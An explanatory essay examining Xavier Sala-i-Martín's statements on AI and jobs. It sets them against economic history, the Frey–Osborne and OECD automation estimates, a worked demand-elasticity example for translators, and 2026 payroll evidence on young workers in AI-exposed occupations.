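# Xavier Sala-i-Martín on whether AI will cause mass unemployment

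## What Sala-i-Martín has said about machines and jobs

Xavier Sala-i-Martín (born 1962) is a Catalan economist and a professor at Columbia University. He studies economic growth, or why incomes rise over the decades and why some countries grow richer than others. He wrote a widely translated textbook on the subject, *Economic Growth*, with Robert Barro, one of his doctoral advisers at Harvard. He has also served as special economic adviser to the competitiveness programme of the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, according to its profile *Xavier Sala-i-Martin*. With Elsa Artadi, he devised the index the Forum used to rank countries. He is a classical liberal who strongly trusts markets and trade. The Catalan public knows him from the television series *Economia en colors* ("Economics in colours") and the books based on it. He told Costa (2018), in *The same technology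 can save the Titanic*, an interview for the Catalan business site VIA Empresa, that the series title plays on his bright jackets and the grey reputation of economics.

One of the subjects he discusses with that public is the fear that machines will leave people without work. His statements are narrower and, in places, much gloomier than the usual summary of his answer, which is that machines have always destroyed jobs and new work has always followed.

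Technological unemployment is economists' term for lasting joblessness that arises because machines replace workers faster than new work appears. A task is one of the activities that make up a job, such as marking exams in a professor's job. Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines or software.

Job losses in one occupation do not amount to technological unemployment if jobs elsewhere make up for them. If software halves the number of bookkeepers while hospitals and restaurants hire at least as many people as the bookkeeping firms let go, total employment has not fallen, however hard the change is on the bookkeepers. The economist Pijoan-Mas makes this distinction in *Cambio Tecnológico y el Futuro del Empleo*, a set of lecture slides on technological change and the future of employment, using the example of computers. When computers entered workplaces in the 1980s, they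 destroyed jobs in routine occupations but created jobs in non-routine ones, both abstract and manual, and net employment did not fall. Pijoan-Mas also reports no net loss of employment over 150 years of technological change, with workers moving to the sectors where productivity grows more slowly. However, the slides add that geographical evidence on robots from the 1990s and 2000s casts some doubt on whether the newer machines leave net employment intact.

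Total employment can rise while a fifty-year-old bookkeeper never again finds work at the old salary. Sala-i-Martín's sharpest warning is about workers like this, though much of what he has said about machines concerns total employment.

### A book, an interview and a lecture in 2018

The debate on automation was intense in 2018. Klaus Schwab, the head of the World Economic Forum, had popularised the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" in a 2016 book. The phrase refers to the simultaneous arrival of robotics, AI, new biology and other technologies, after earlier revolutions based on steam, on electricity and the combustion engine, and on digital electronics. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, had estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk. Sala-i-Martín entered the debate with a book of popular essays, *La invasió dels robots i altres relats* ("The invasion of the robots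 and other stories"), the second volume of *Economia en colors*.

The boldest form of his thesis comes from the publisher's synopsis of the Spanish edition, *La invasión de los robots*, on the bookseller Blackwell's site. It promises that readers will learn why "all the industrial revolutions end up creating more jobs than they destroy". The publisher's wording probably follows the argument of the title essay, but a short text written to sell a book is likely to leave out qualifications. The synopsis lists this promise alongside curiosities such as why some countries have more swindlers than others and why impatience can ruin children.

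Even taken at face value, the sentence is a weaker claim than it seems. It covers every industrial revolution so far but gives no time limit, so "end up" is compatible with decades of hardship along the way. It is about the number of jobs, not what they pay or whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. Applying it to the present revolution requires a further inference. The synopsis encourages that inference by opening with a technological revolution that raises many questions, but does not state it explicitly.

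Costa's interview appeared on 19 March 2018, as Sala-i-Martín was about to present the book in Barcelona. The text is an edited conversation in English translation, and it covers Nokia, religious fundamentalism, Catalan independence and the chemistry of happiness. It does not directly address unemployment, but it does show that Sala-i-Martín is far from being a general optimist about technology. He gave sonar as an example of a technology with both good and harmful uses. Engineers developed it after the Titanic sank, to find ice under water, and it saved thousands of lives. The same technique later let parents learn the sex of an unborn child, and he linked it to some 200 million abortions in China under the one-child policy. He concluded that a technology's effects depend on the people who use it.

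He was not confident about those people. He saw intelligent weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by building them whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. He said Western countries and China would both build them, and everyone would be worse off. He then said he was sure that China had already cloned human beings, though he offered no evidence, and asked how the West would react. He continued, "We are witnessing the last generations of homo sapiens."

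In Costa's interview, Sala-i-Martín bases that remark on weapons and cloning, not jobs. VIA Empresa's *Your job learns before you do*, an article about automation and work, cites it directly after discussing what robots cannot do, so a reader could easily take it for a forecast about the labour market. The article adds that he had made the remark a number of times. A person can believe that the economy will always find something for people to do and still fear what people will do to each other or to their own species.

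Sala-i-Martín's third statement of 2018, a lecture at the International Insurance Convention, bears most directly on employment but is also the hardest to attribute. The surviving account is *El trabajo en la cuarta revolución industrial*, an article by Avendaño Cruz, who directed economic studies at Fasecolda, the association of Colombian insurers. Avendaño Cruz based the article on notes taken during the lecture and added the views of other writers, including Martin Ford, Andrés Oppenheimer and Ryan Avent. The claim that technology is now growing exponentially, for instance, comes from the added reading. Only the passages that name Sala-i-Martín can be attributed to him, and even these are a listener's paraphrase.

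Those passages fall into two parts that point to different conclusions. In the first, Sala-i-Martín recounts the history of economic growth. For thousands of years, average world income stayed at around 500 dollars a person despite remarkable inventions, and after the Industrial Revolution it climbed to about 9,000. Earlier revolutions destroyed work, but they also created new activities that employed the displaced workers, as the car did for people who had made their living from horses.

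Sala-i-Martín then qualified this. He called the fourth industrial revolution "la madre de todas las revoluciones", the mother of all revolutions, because it combines many technologies that could each have made a revolution alone. According to Avendaño Cruz's notes, its main problem is that for the first time machines will replace the human brain instead of human muscle, and that lawyers, economists, journalists and doctors who lose their jobs after decades of study cannot easily change profession. In the next sentence of the article, Avendaño Cruz writes that this is to blame for the impoverishment of the middle classes and the rise of populist movements. The sentence reads as a continuation of Sala-i-Martín's point, but the text doesn't make clear which of them drew that conclusion.

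The history and the warning are compatible, because the history is about the total number of jobs and the warning is about whether particular people can get the new ones. A country could end up with as many jobs as before and still have many former lawyers who are bitter about the change. But if the earlier revolutions went well because displaced workers could move into new jobs, and this one displaces people who have trouble doing so, then the past is a less reliable guide than the blurb suggests.

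### From Davos to *Entre el paradís i l'apocalipsi*

Sala-i-Martín dates his serious interest in AI to a meeting in Davos with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who described a catastrophic future brought about by the technology. In an interview with the Catalan newspaper Ara, published in English as *Trump is destroying the engine that made America powerful* (2025), he said that he did not know much about AI at the time and decided to study it. The interview places the meeting seven years earlier, around 2018, the year of the robot book and the insurance lecture. So by his own account, he knew little about AI when he made his first public statements on robots and jobs, though he knew the history of earlier machines very well. Those statements may still be right, but they rest on that history.

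Most of the evidence from the period between the two books comes from his speakers' bureau. HiCue Speakers' *Xavier Sala i Martín*, an older page with an economic outlook for 2023, offered a lecture on the fourth industrial revolution with the message that only the companies and countries that adapt will survive. In a first-person passage on the same page, he says he is very optimistic about the economy of the 2020s and gives five reasons. One is that the pandemic sped up the adoption of digital technologies, which will make people more productive. None of the five is about the number of jobs, so the passage shows little more than his optimistic temperament.

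The study that began in Davos led to a book on AI, *Entre el paradís i l'apocalipsi* ("Between paradise and the apocalypse"), published in Catalan in 2025. Ara's *Joan Oller recommends a book to understand the so-called artificial intelligence* (2025) gives its subtitle in English as "The Economics of Artificial Intelligence". The publisher's tone had changed since 2018. In the blurb, reproduced in Ebooks Depository's *Entre el paradís i l'apocalipsi* (2025), the publisher asks whether AI will open the gates of a paradise in which computers make life easier or end the world as people know it, and offers no answer. A blurb is weak evidence either way, but this one lacks the flat assurance about jobs that had helped to sell the robot book.

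The Ara interview of 19 April 2025 is the best source for his mature view, because he answers questions about work himself. However, only two of his answers are about employment, and most of the interview is about tariffs, American universities and schooling. The English version is also a clumsy translation from the Catalan that at one point refers to Sala-i-Martín as a woman, so its exact wording is not very reliable.

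In the first of the two answers, Sala-i-Martín said he did not believe Bill Gates's prediction that people will work two days a week. He gave a reason that he also used against an old forecast by John Maynard Keynes, which is that as people become able to afford today's standard of living with less work, they come to want things that do not exist yet. In the second answer, he said that the effect of AI on a job has to be judged task by task, and he used his own job as the example. He said ChatGPT will influence some of a professor's tasks, replace others and leave the rest unchanged, and that he would be delighted if it marked the exams. He thought there was hardly any job in which AI would replace every task.

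In the same conversation he ranked AI with agriculture, the steam engine and electricity among the great ideas of human history. He said that farming made food cheap and AI makes intelligence cheap. He made a similar point in the insurance lecture, about machines doing the work of the brain instead of muscle, but here he expressed no alarm. Asked whether machines could surpass human intelligence, he replied that no mathematical theorem rules it out, though nobody yet knew how to get there. His answer suggests he is not certain that people will always keep the better part of the work.

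He had not become an enthusiast either. He complained that people mistake a machine that predicts words for one that tells the truth, and cited the case of a Belgian man whom a chatbot had talked into suicide. He also argued that the Trump administration had taken its tariff formula from ChatGPT, and that the world might be facing the first global economic crisis caused by artificial intelligence. He attributed the formula to ChatGPT because the published tariffs and the chatbot's answer both divided a country's trade deficit by its imports. The match is suggestive, but the formula is simple enough that a person could have come up with it unaided.

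The bureau's current page, HiCue Speakers' *Xavier Sala-i-Martín*, has no date but lists the 2025 book. It advertises a lecture on the role of people in the age of AI, in which he proposes an AI that complements human work and challenges the idea that technology replaces workers. This is the clearest denial of replacement in the record, but the wording is again someone else's, written to sell a lecture to companies. The older page had nearly the same sentence. The current page adds that AI has so far lowered production costs, but that businesses have yet to reorganise their work to raise productivity substantially. This addition sounds more like an economist's own point. If he is right, firms had barely begun to change how they use labour when the bureau wrote the page, so the calm labour market up to then was weak evidence about what would follow.

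### The thesis and its premises

Sala-i-Martín's own statements support, at most, the thesis that AI will change most jobs but eliminate few of them outright, and that people will keep working because they will keep wanting more. He notes that earlier industrial revolutions destroyed many jobs and that new activities absorbed the workers. He presents this as a reason not to expect the end of work. He does not predict in these statements that total employment will hold up under AI, give a number or date for the creation of new jobs, or say that displaced professionals will recover their incomes. The categorical versions of the thesis, with the word "all" and the denial that technology replaces workers, come from a publisher and a speakers' bureau.

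The argument has three premises:

1. Workers whom machines displaced in the past have found new work.
2. Human wants grow with income, so people do not stop at the standard of living they once hoped for.
3. AI takes over tasks, and seldom whole jobs.

Sala-i-Martín has not presented these three premises together. The first comes from 2018 and the other two from the 2025 interview, after he had studied the technology. The first generalises from three industrial revolutions, which is a small sample, and in 2018 he himself named how the fourth differs from them. The second and third give reasons to expect the pattern to continue, which the first does not. But the second depends on the third, because growing wants create work for people only as long as machines cannot do all the additional work as well and as cheaply. The third was his judgment of the AI systems of April 2025, which have improved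 a great deal since.

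## Past technologies, new jobs and growing wants

Sala-i-Martín's appeal to history amounts to a short argument:

1. Earlier industrial revolutions destroyed a great many jobs.
2. New activities later employed at least as many people as the old ones had let go.
3. AI resembles the earlier technologies in the respects that mattered for jobs.
4. Therefore new activities will employ the people whom AI displaces.

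He has said the first two things outright but stops short of the conclusion. He comes closest to line 3 in the Ara interview, where he ranks AI with agriculture, steam and electricity. But that ranking is about importance, and an important technology may not help workers on any timescale they would care about. By his own account, average income hardly moved during the thousands of years in which farming spread, so farming did little for ordinary people's incomes until much later inventions joined it.

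### Horses and cars

His example in the lecture was the car. According to Avendaño Cruz, he said it destroyed the jobs of everyone who lived off the horse, but more than made up for them with work in building, selling, driving and repairing cars and in laying roads. Fast long-distance travel later led to mass tourism and amusement parks, which nobody had been able to imagine.

A well-informed observer in 1900 might have predicted the jobs for mechanics and road crews, but probably not the jobs in package holidays. This is a fair answer to anyone who argues that there will be no new jobs because nobody can name them. It is not evidence that new jobs will come, since people would be equally unable to name them if none were coming.

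The figures for the car support him. The McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) estimated that the car had added about seven million American jobs by 1950, net of those it destroyed, or roughly a tenth of the workforce. However, most of those seven million people would have had other jobs without cars, so the estimate is good evidence of where people went but much weaker evidence that the car raised total employment. It also helped that many of them could switch easily, as a coachman could learn to drive a lorry in weeks.

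### From the farm to the office

The move out of farming was far larger. According to census figures, about two thirds of Spanish workers were in agriculture around 1900, and the rest were split about equally between industry and services. Agriculture still employed nearly half of workers in 1950. Today it employs about 4 percent, industry and construction together about a fifth, and services roughly three quarters. In the United States, only about 40 percent of workers were on farms in 1900, and the rest were split fairly evenly between industry and services. Farms now employ under 2 percent of American workers and services about four fifths.

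Higher farm productivity did this in two steps. In a village of 100 workers, 60 might grow food. If output per farm worker doubles and the villagers want only a fifth more food, 36 people can grow all of it and the other 24 need different work. Food also becomes cheaper, so families that already eat enough spend what they save on clothes, schooling or travel, and the 24 find work supplying those things. This is how total employment could hold up over the 150 years that Pijoan-Mas surveys.

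Spain's transition was harder than the percentages suggest. More than a million Spaniards left for jobs in France, Germany and Switzerland in the 1960s and early 1970s, so factories abroad employed some of the workers who left Spanish farms. Then, between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, unemployment in Spain rose from about 5 percent to above 20. Economists mostly attribute this rise to the oil shocks and Spain's labour institutions, and very little of it to machines. Still, whether displaced workers find new jobs evidently depends on much more than technology.

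Predictions that work would run out have a poor record. The IMF (2016) describes a wave of fear about computers in the United States in the 1950s and early 1960s. In the following decades, unemployment was generally stable and employment rose. According to El Cronista's *No hay buenas noticias para el trabajo*, the philosopher André Gorz announced in 1984 that microelectronics would abolish work, and thought wage labour might stop being a central concern by the end of the century. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, calls the underlying idea, that there is a fixed amount of work, "just totally wrong", MIT News reports.

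More recent machines also fit the pattern, up to a point. In *El Futuro del Empleo*, a set of slides from the research department of the bank BBVA, Domenech (2018) compared 40 countries and found that the more digitalised ones had lower unemployment. He warned that this does not establish cause. Rich countries could easily have both more computers and better-run labour markets. A study he cites by Graetz and Michaels is more informative, although few of the industrial robots it covers did work like a lawyer's. It found that in 14 industries and 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, robots raised productivity and wages and lowered prices without reducing total employment.

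### Why people do not stop at enough

In the village, the 24 former farm workers found jobs because their neighbours wanted more than food. Sala-i-Martín used the same idea in Ara to reject Gates's and Keynes's forecasts of short working weeks. People could work very little today if they were content with a 1930s standard of living, in a house without hot water or a smartphone. One day they may be able to reach the 2025 standard by working four hours a week, he said, but they will not want to, because they will want the phones and travel of the future.

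The arithmetic is plausible. For people to live as they do now while working four hours a week instead of forty, output per hour would have to rise tenfold, which takes about 116 years at 2 percent growth a year. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes expected living standards in the advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold in a century and the working week to fall to 15 hours. Living standards have risen about as much as he expected, but hours have fallen far less, as one would expect from Sala-i-Martín's argument.

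People did take some of the gain as free time, though. A full-time week in the rich countries was often around 48 hours when Keynes wrote and is now 40 or less. Holidays are also longer, and people spend many more years in retirement. Besides growing wants, the week stopped shrinking because employers usually set the hours, and because a worker whose rent has risen as fast as their pay cannot choose to live cheaply on two days' wages.

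Gates has since become more worried. In a column in Ara (2026), an economist counts him among the influential people who say that this time the economy may not create enough jobs to replace those that disappear. The columnist is more sympathetic to Keynes than Sala-i-Martín is, and suggests that Keynes may have been wrong only about the date, because people in a prosperous economy could come to prefer a 15-hour week.

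Sala-i-Martín's reply is a good answer to the prediction that people will choose to stop working, but a much weaker one to the fear that nobody will want to hire them. Growing wants sustain the demand for labour only if people are needed to make the goods. Suppose the villagers' new taste for clothes would once have employed 24 tailors. If a machine lets one tailor do the work of eight, three tailors are enough, and the villagers would have to want eight times as many clothes to employ all 24. If the machine needs no tailor, more demand for clothes will not create any tailoring jobs.

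Letras Libres (2017) reports that Detroit's three largest companies employed 1.2 million people in 1990, while Silicon Valley's three largest employed 137,000 in 2014 with similar revenue. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since a dollar bought more in 1990 and the payrolls leave out suppliers and everyone who earns a living on the companies' platforms. Even so, a society could shift much of its spending from cars to software and need far fewer workers to meet that demand.

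Economists usually reply that machines are never available in unlimited numbers, so even if they do everything better than people, it makes sense to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. This is correct as long as machines and the energy to run them stay scarce, but it sets no lower limit on the wages people would earn for the remaining work.

A more hopeful possibility is that some of what people want is the company or attention of other people. The columnist in Ara expects considerable demand for such services in sectors that do not face foreign competition, because people will not want only robots to care for them. A Catalan exporter, by contrast, will have to cut costs with AI if a Chinese rival does, whatever the effect on jobs. If this is right, new wants may keep many people employed, but in a narrower range of work than the history of the car suggests.

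### The Luddites and the wages of their time

Clothes are an apt choice for the village example because textiles were the first industry in which machines displaced workers on a large scale. Avendaño Cruz mentions the Luddites in the article on the 2018 lecture, but credits the Luddite example to a book by Andrés Oppenheimer, not to Sala-i-Martín.

Protests broke out in Nottingham on 11 March 1811, when the long war with Napoleon had made food scarce and expensive, according to Universitat de Girona's *Preguntes de cap setmana 95*, and attacks on machinery then spread as far north as Wakefield. The historian Robert Skidelsky, in the World Economic Forum's *Death to machines?* (2014), describes the rebels as mainly weavers who believed that new machines were robbing them of their wages and jobs. That description fits Lancashire, where the crowds attacked power looms, better than Nottinghamshire,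 where the men were framework knitters and the stocking frame they worked on was more than two hundred years old. The knitters objected to employers who used the frame to make shoddy goods, hired people who had served no apprenticeship, and cut rates of pay. In Yorkshire the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, broke frames that did threaten to make their craft worthless. The government sent thousands of soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made machine breaking punishable by death, although Lord Byron spoke against the law in the House of Lords, as *Neo-Luddites* (2014) recounts.

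Most Luddites were defending the pay and standing of a particular trade, so it is too simple to treat them as people who wrongly thought machines would put an end to work. The weavers had good reason to defend their trade. Britain had about a quarter of a million handloom weavers in the 1820s but only some tens of thousands by 1850, after decades in which their earnings had fallen by more than half.

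David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, came to accept that workers could have a case against machinery because it might reduce total employment. Angusto recounts in *Innovació de producte i de procés* the numerical example Ricardo gave in the third edition of his *Principles*. A farmer has a capital of 20,000 pounds, of which 7,000 is in fixed assets and 13,000 supports the workers. The farmer sets half the workers to build a machine worth 7,500. Afterwards the farmer makes the same profit as before, but only 5,500 is left to support workers, and those it can't support lose their jobs. Food production has fallen too, so there is no abundance of cheap goods to create demand elsewhere. The example shows that job losses in one place don't automatically lead to job gains in another. Ricardo still thought that new savings would eventually employ people again, and he did not want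 to discourage machinery.

The economic historian Robert Allen found in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. From about 1790 to 1840, wages were close to flat and the rate of profit roughly doubled. Wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 percent between 1840 and 1900 compared with 90 percent. Allen's explanation is that the new technology made capital scarce and only profits could supply the savings to build more of it, so workers gained once enough capital had accumulated.

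Some economists dispute this. Gregory Clark, using other price data, found that real wages grew considerably faster in the early nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), agreed that the purchasing power of wages lagged behind output, but found that labour's share of national income hardly changed. On this reading, purchasing power lagged because the things workers bought, especially food, became expensive relative to the things they made, and machines would be much less to blame. The difference matters a great deal for anyone using the episode to forecast the effects of AI.

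The pessimists may still be right about living standards. El Temps (2014), in an article it took from *The Economist*, reports that most economic historians see very little improvement in Britain in the century after the first industrial revolution began. Employment grew with the population throughout these decades, so there was no lasting overall shortage of jobs, but someone who started work in 1800 could reach old age having gained very little. Avendaño Cruz ends by suggesting that the coming decades may repeat this pattern.

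### Brain work and the fate of the horse

When handloom weavers lost their work, their children could find jobs in mills and on railways, and later as office clerks. The next wave of automation might be different, for the reason Sala-i-Martín himself gave in 2018. He said that machines were about to replace brain work and that displaced professionals could not easily retrain.

He overstated it a little by calling this the first time in history. Calculating machines and then computers had already taken over much of clerks' arithmetic and filing, and many of those clerks, or their children, moved into non-routine work. Susskind (2023) points out that AI has upset the old division between routine tasks that machines can take over and non-routine ones that they cannot. This affects the jobs that displaced workers could move into as well as the jobs under threat. When machines took over lifting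 and hauling, people could move into mental work, but it is much less obvious what work they could move into next.

The point about training is also sound. A doctor of fifty who loses their work to software has perhaps fifteen working years left to recover the cost of training for a new profession. If the training takes ten years, it is hardly worth starting. The realistic alternatives are jobs that take little training, and most of those pay far less. This would not raise unemployment for long, but people used to much higher incomes than the weavers had would go through what the weavers did.

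Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model AI as the latest form of a process that has run for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. As automation makes some things cheap, spending shifts towards whatever remains hard to automate, as it once shifted from food to services. In such a model, people keep their value as long as something essential still needs them. Philippe Aghion, who has since won the Nobel prize, still expects AI to create both jobs and growth if governments adopt the right policies, according to El Deber's *Nobel de Economía defiende que la IA destruirá empleos* (2026). Some other laureates are less confident, and a month later they signed a statement asking for institutions that could manage large-scale job losses, according to Forbes México's *Premios Nobel y otros expertos piden medidas urgentes para afrontar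 el impacto* (2026).

The most uncomfortable objection to Sala-i-Martín's example is that the horses, unlike the drivers and grooms, did not find new work when the car arrived. Wassily Leontief, another Nobel laureate, predicted that machines would replace people as the tractor had replaced the horse, a comparison that El Temps (2014) raised in an interview about automation. According to Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), England had more working horses in 1901 than ever before, about 3.25 million, although steam engines had been spreading for over a century. The railways had increased the need for horses to carry goods to and from the stations. By 1924 fewer than two million were left. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which a horse could have kept its job, but that wage no longer covered the cost of its feed.

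By 1900, new machines had long been making more work for horses, but that record stopped being a guide once an engine could do nearly everything a horse was hired for. Unlike horses, people own property and vote, so they could live off the machines' output even if nobody hired them, though they would still be out of work. People have stayed in work so far because they can learn to do something else, and Sala-i-Martín warned in 2018 that for many professionals this now takes too long.

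## Jobs, tasks and the estimate that 47 percent of jobs were at risk

How many professionals will have to learn something else depends on how much of their present work AI takes over. Sala-i-Martín argued in Ara that AI will take over some tasks, such as a professor's marking, but hardly ever a whole job. Looking at jobs task by task is sensible, but it mostly shows whether a job will still exist. People looking for work also need to know how many people employers will hire to do it. Christmann, Muñoz Martínez and colleagues write in *Robòtica, intel·ligència artificial i mercat de treball a Catalunya* that if a machine takes over secondary tasks, workers have more time for the ones where they add most value. If it takes over the core of the job, or a large number of tasks, employment is more likely to fall. Marking is a secondary task for a professor at Columbia, but it is the whole job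 for someone an exam board pays to mark scripts.

### Where the 47 percent came from

Carl Frey, an economic historian, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, judged whole occupations instead of tasks in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They began with a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. At a workshop in Oxford, they worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of the occupation's tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. They labelled only occupations they felt sure about.

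They used these labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Its inputs were nine scores from the database, mostly for abilities that Frey and Osborne thought computers lacked, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The classifier then calculated the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Frey and Osborne counted occupations above 70 percent as high risk, and these employed 47 percent of American workers.

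The estimate put the risk of automation at 99 percent for telemarketers and 98 percent for bookkeeping clerks. The risk was between 3 and 4 percent for university teachers and lawyers and under 1 percent for doctors, so the estimate does not support Sala-i-Martín's warning about brain work.

The 98 percent is the classifier's confidence that bookkeeping resembles the occupations the workshop had labelled automatable. It is not the share of bookkeepers who will lose their jobs, or the share of their work that software can do. Frey and Osborne were explicit that they were measuring technical feasibility. They did not try to predict how many jobs firms would actually automate, which also depends on wages, the price of the machines, regulation and public resistance. They gave the timing only as "perhaps a decade or two". Even if firms did automate all the occupations at risk, unemployment would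 not reach 47 percent, because many of the displaced workers would find other work.

A more serious weakness is that the whole estimate depends on the researchers' judgments about 70 occupations. A classifier can extend those judgments to another 632 occupations but cannot correct them, and the researchers assumed that computers could not be original.

### Why the OECD arrived at 9 percent

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied to Frey and Osborne in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found that an average of 9 percent of jobs across 21 countries were at high risk, with 12 percent in Spain and 6 percent in South Korea. Canela (2016) reported these main results for Catalan readers in *L'automatització i el treball*.

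Frey and Osborne had treated all bookkeeping clerks as doing the same work. Arntz and her co-authors used an international survey in which individual workers report what they do on the job, and only about a quarter of the bookkeeping clerks did work that involved neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. The three economists estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with the tasks that American workers reported, then used the result to calculate a separate risk for each worker in every country. Many people in high-risk occupations did enough hard-to-automate tasks to bring their own risk below 70 percent, and the estimated share of American jobs at risk fell from 47 percent to 9 percent.

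The method explains some of that fall. Risks that a statistical model predicts from survey answers tend to bunch towards the middle, so fewer of them cross the fixed threshold for high risk, and a worker at 69 percent counts as safe. In another OECD paper, from 2018, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini used more detailed occupational data and put 14 percent of jobs at high risk, with a further 32 percent likely to change a great deal. Arntz and her co-authors started from the Oxford scores and so kept the 2013 workshop's opinion of what computers could do, which means the gap between 47 and 9 percent has little to do with any disagreement about machines.

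The OECD reply supports Sala-i-Martín's point that jobs are bundles of tasks. Canela, a biochemist at the University of Barcelona, thought even the lower figures encouraged too much pessimism, because they were based on the assumption that nothing else changes and nobody creates new jobs. But Canela also expected that people with few skills and little flexibility would not find other work.

In 2018, Frey and Osborne complained that readers had taken their figure as a prediction of an employment apocalypse. They also defended judging whole occupations. The OECD economists had let a worker's education and other personal characteristics affect the estimated risk, but Frey and Osborne argued that a self-driving lorry makes a driver redundant whether or not the driver has a degree. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), they accepted that AI had moved into some creative and social work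 they had once thought safe, especially work that people do through a screen. They expected dealing with people in person to keep its value. They thought AI would let less skilled people compete in many occupations, which would hold down pay without abolishing the jobs, much as Uber did to taxi drivers.

### The same job with fewer people in it

Suppose that 100 translators work in a town and AI starts doing 40 percent of the work on every page at no cost. Each page now needs 0.6 times as much labour. If the price also falls to 0.6 times its old level, customers will order more pages. How many more depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. With a constant elasticity, the number of pages is multiplied by 0.6^(−*e*). Employment is pages multiplied by labour per page, so it becomes

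0.6 × 0.6^(−*e*) = 0.6^(1−*e*)

times its old level.

| Price elasticity (*e*) | Pages sold (before AI = 100) | Translators employed (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 77 |
| 1 | 167 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 215 | 129 |

In all three cases the job survives and the translators keep 60 percent of their tasks, just as Sala-i-Martín expects. But in the first case 23 of them have to leave, and in the last case the town needs 29 more.

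The example assumes that labour is the only cost, that competition passes the whole saving on to customers, and that wages, hours and quality stay the same. If labour were only half the cost of a page, the price would fall by 20 percent instead of 40, and *e* would have to be about 2.3 to keep all 100 translators in work. If the agencies kept the saving as profit and left the price alone, 40 translators would lose their jobs whatever the elasticity. The formula also leaves out the jobs that customers can create in other trades by spending the money they save. It describes only one occupation, so it cannot be used to estimate unemployment in the whole economy.

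Elasticity also changes over time. Christmann and colleagues, citing the economist James Bessen, point out that in a saturated market a lower price may not raise sales enough to prevent job losses. Bessen found that this happened in the American textile, steel and car industries. When cloth was expensive, price cuts raised sales so much that the mills hired more people. Once most families had plenty of clothes, further improvements in the machines reduced employment. Law arguably has many potential customers who can't yet afford it, so it could still be at the early stage. Payroll processing probably isn't, since a firm with 50 employees needs 50 payslips however cheap they become.

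### Machines that predict words

In the same 2025 interview, Sala-i-Martín said that AI was not yet intelligent. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems one has never seen before, rather than problems one has seen fourteen times. He called ChatGPT a statistical prediction machine that can add "Arsenal" to "Madrid lost to" without knowing what Madrid is or what it means to lose. He said people think it is intelligent because it writes, and until now writing and intelligence had always gone together.

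This account of the mechanism is still roughly right. A language model produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation. But that doesn't mean it can only repeat what it has seen, because getting the next line of a new proof right may require working out the proof. Besides training models to imitate text, developers now train them on problems with checkable answers and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Sala-i-Martín was partly right that making models bigger would not be enough, but developers found other ways to improve them.

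Nobody has seen the solution to an open conjecture, so resolving one is a fair test by his own definition. AI passed this test repeatedly in 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, found a completely new construction in the proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by an analyst writing as djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000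 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude.

This makes his description of what the machines could do outdated, but not everything he said about them. He never ruled out that they might surpass human intelligence. His complaint that people trust a chatbot to tell them the truth also holds up better than his remark about unfamiliar problems. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and tests can catch many of the mistakes in a program. No comparable check exists for legal advice or a hospital's plan for its elderly patients, so someone competent still has to read them, which takes time and gives employers a reason to keep that person.

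The claim that hardly any job will lose all its tasks could therefore remain true but become much less reassuring. If AI did 90 percent of the translators' work instead of 40 percent, the same formula with *e* at 0.5 would leave 32 of the 100 in work. With *e* at 1.5, 316 translators would have work, but only if customers ordered about 32 times as many pages as before. Few markets could grow that much before customers had all they wanted.

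### Employment since ChatGPT

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month, and sort occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. So far there is no sign of mass job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group.

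Workers aged 22 to 25 have done worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed work is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15 percent with data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

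Employers did this mainly by hiring fewer young people. Departures fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Layoff counts miss graduates who are never hired, so they are a poor measure of this kind of change. The authors also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the model, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

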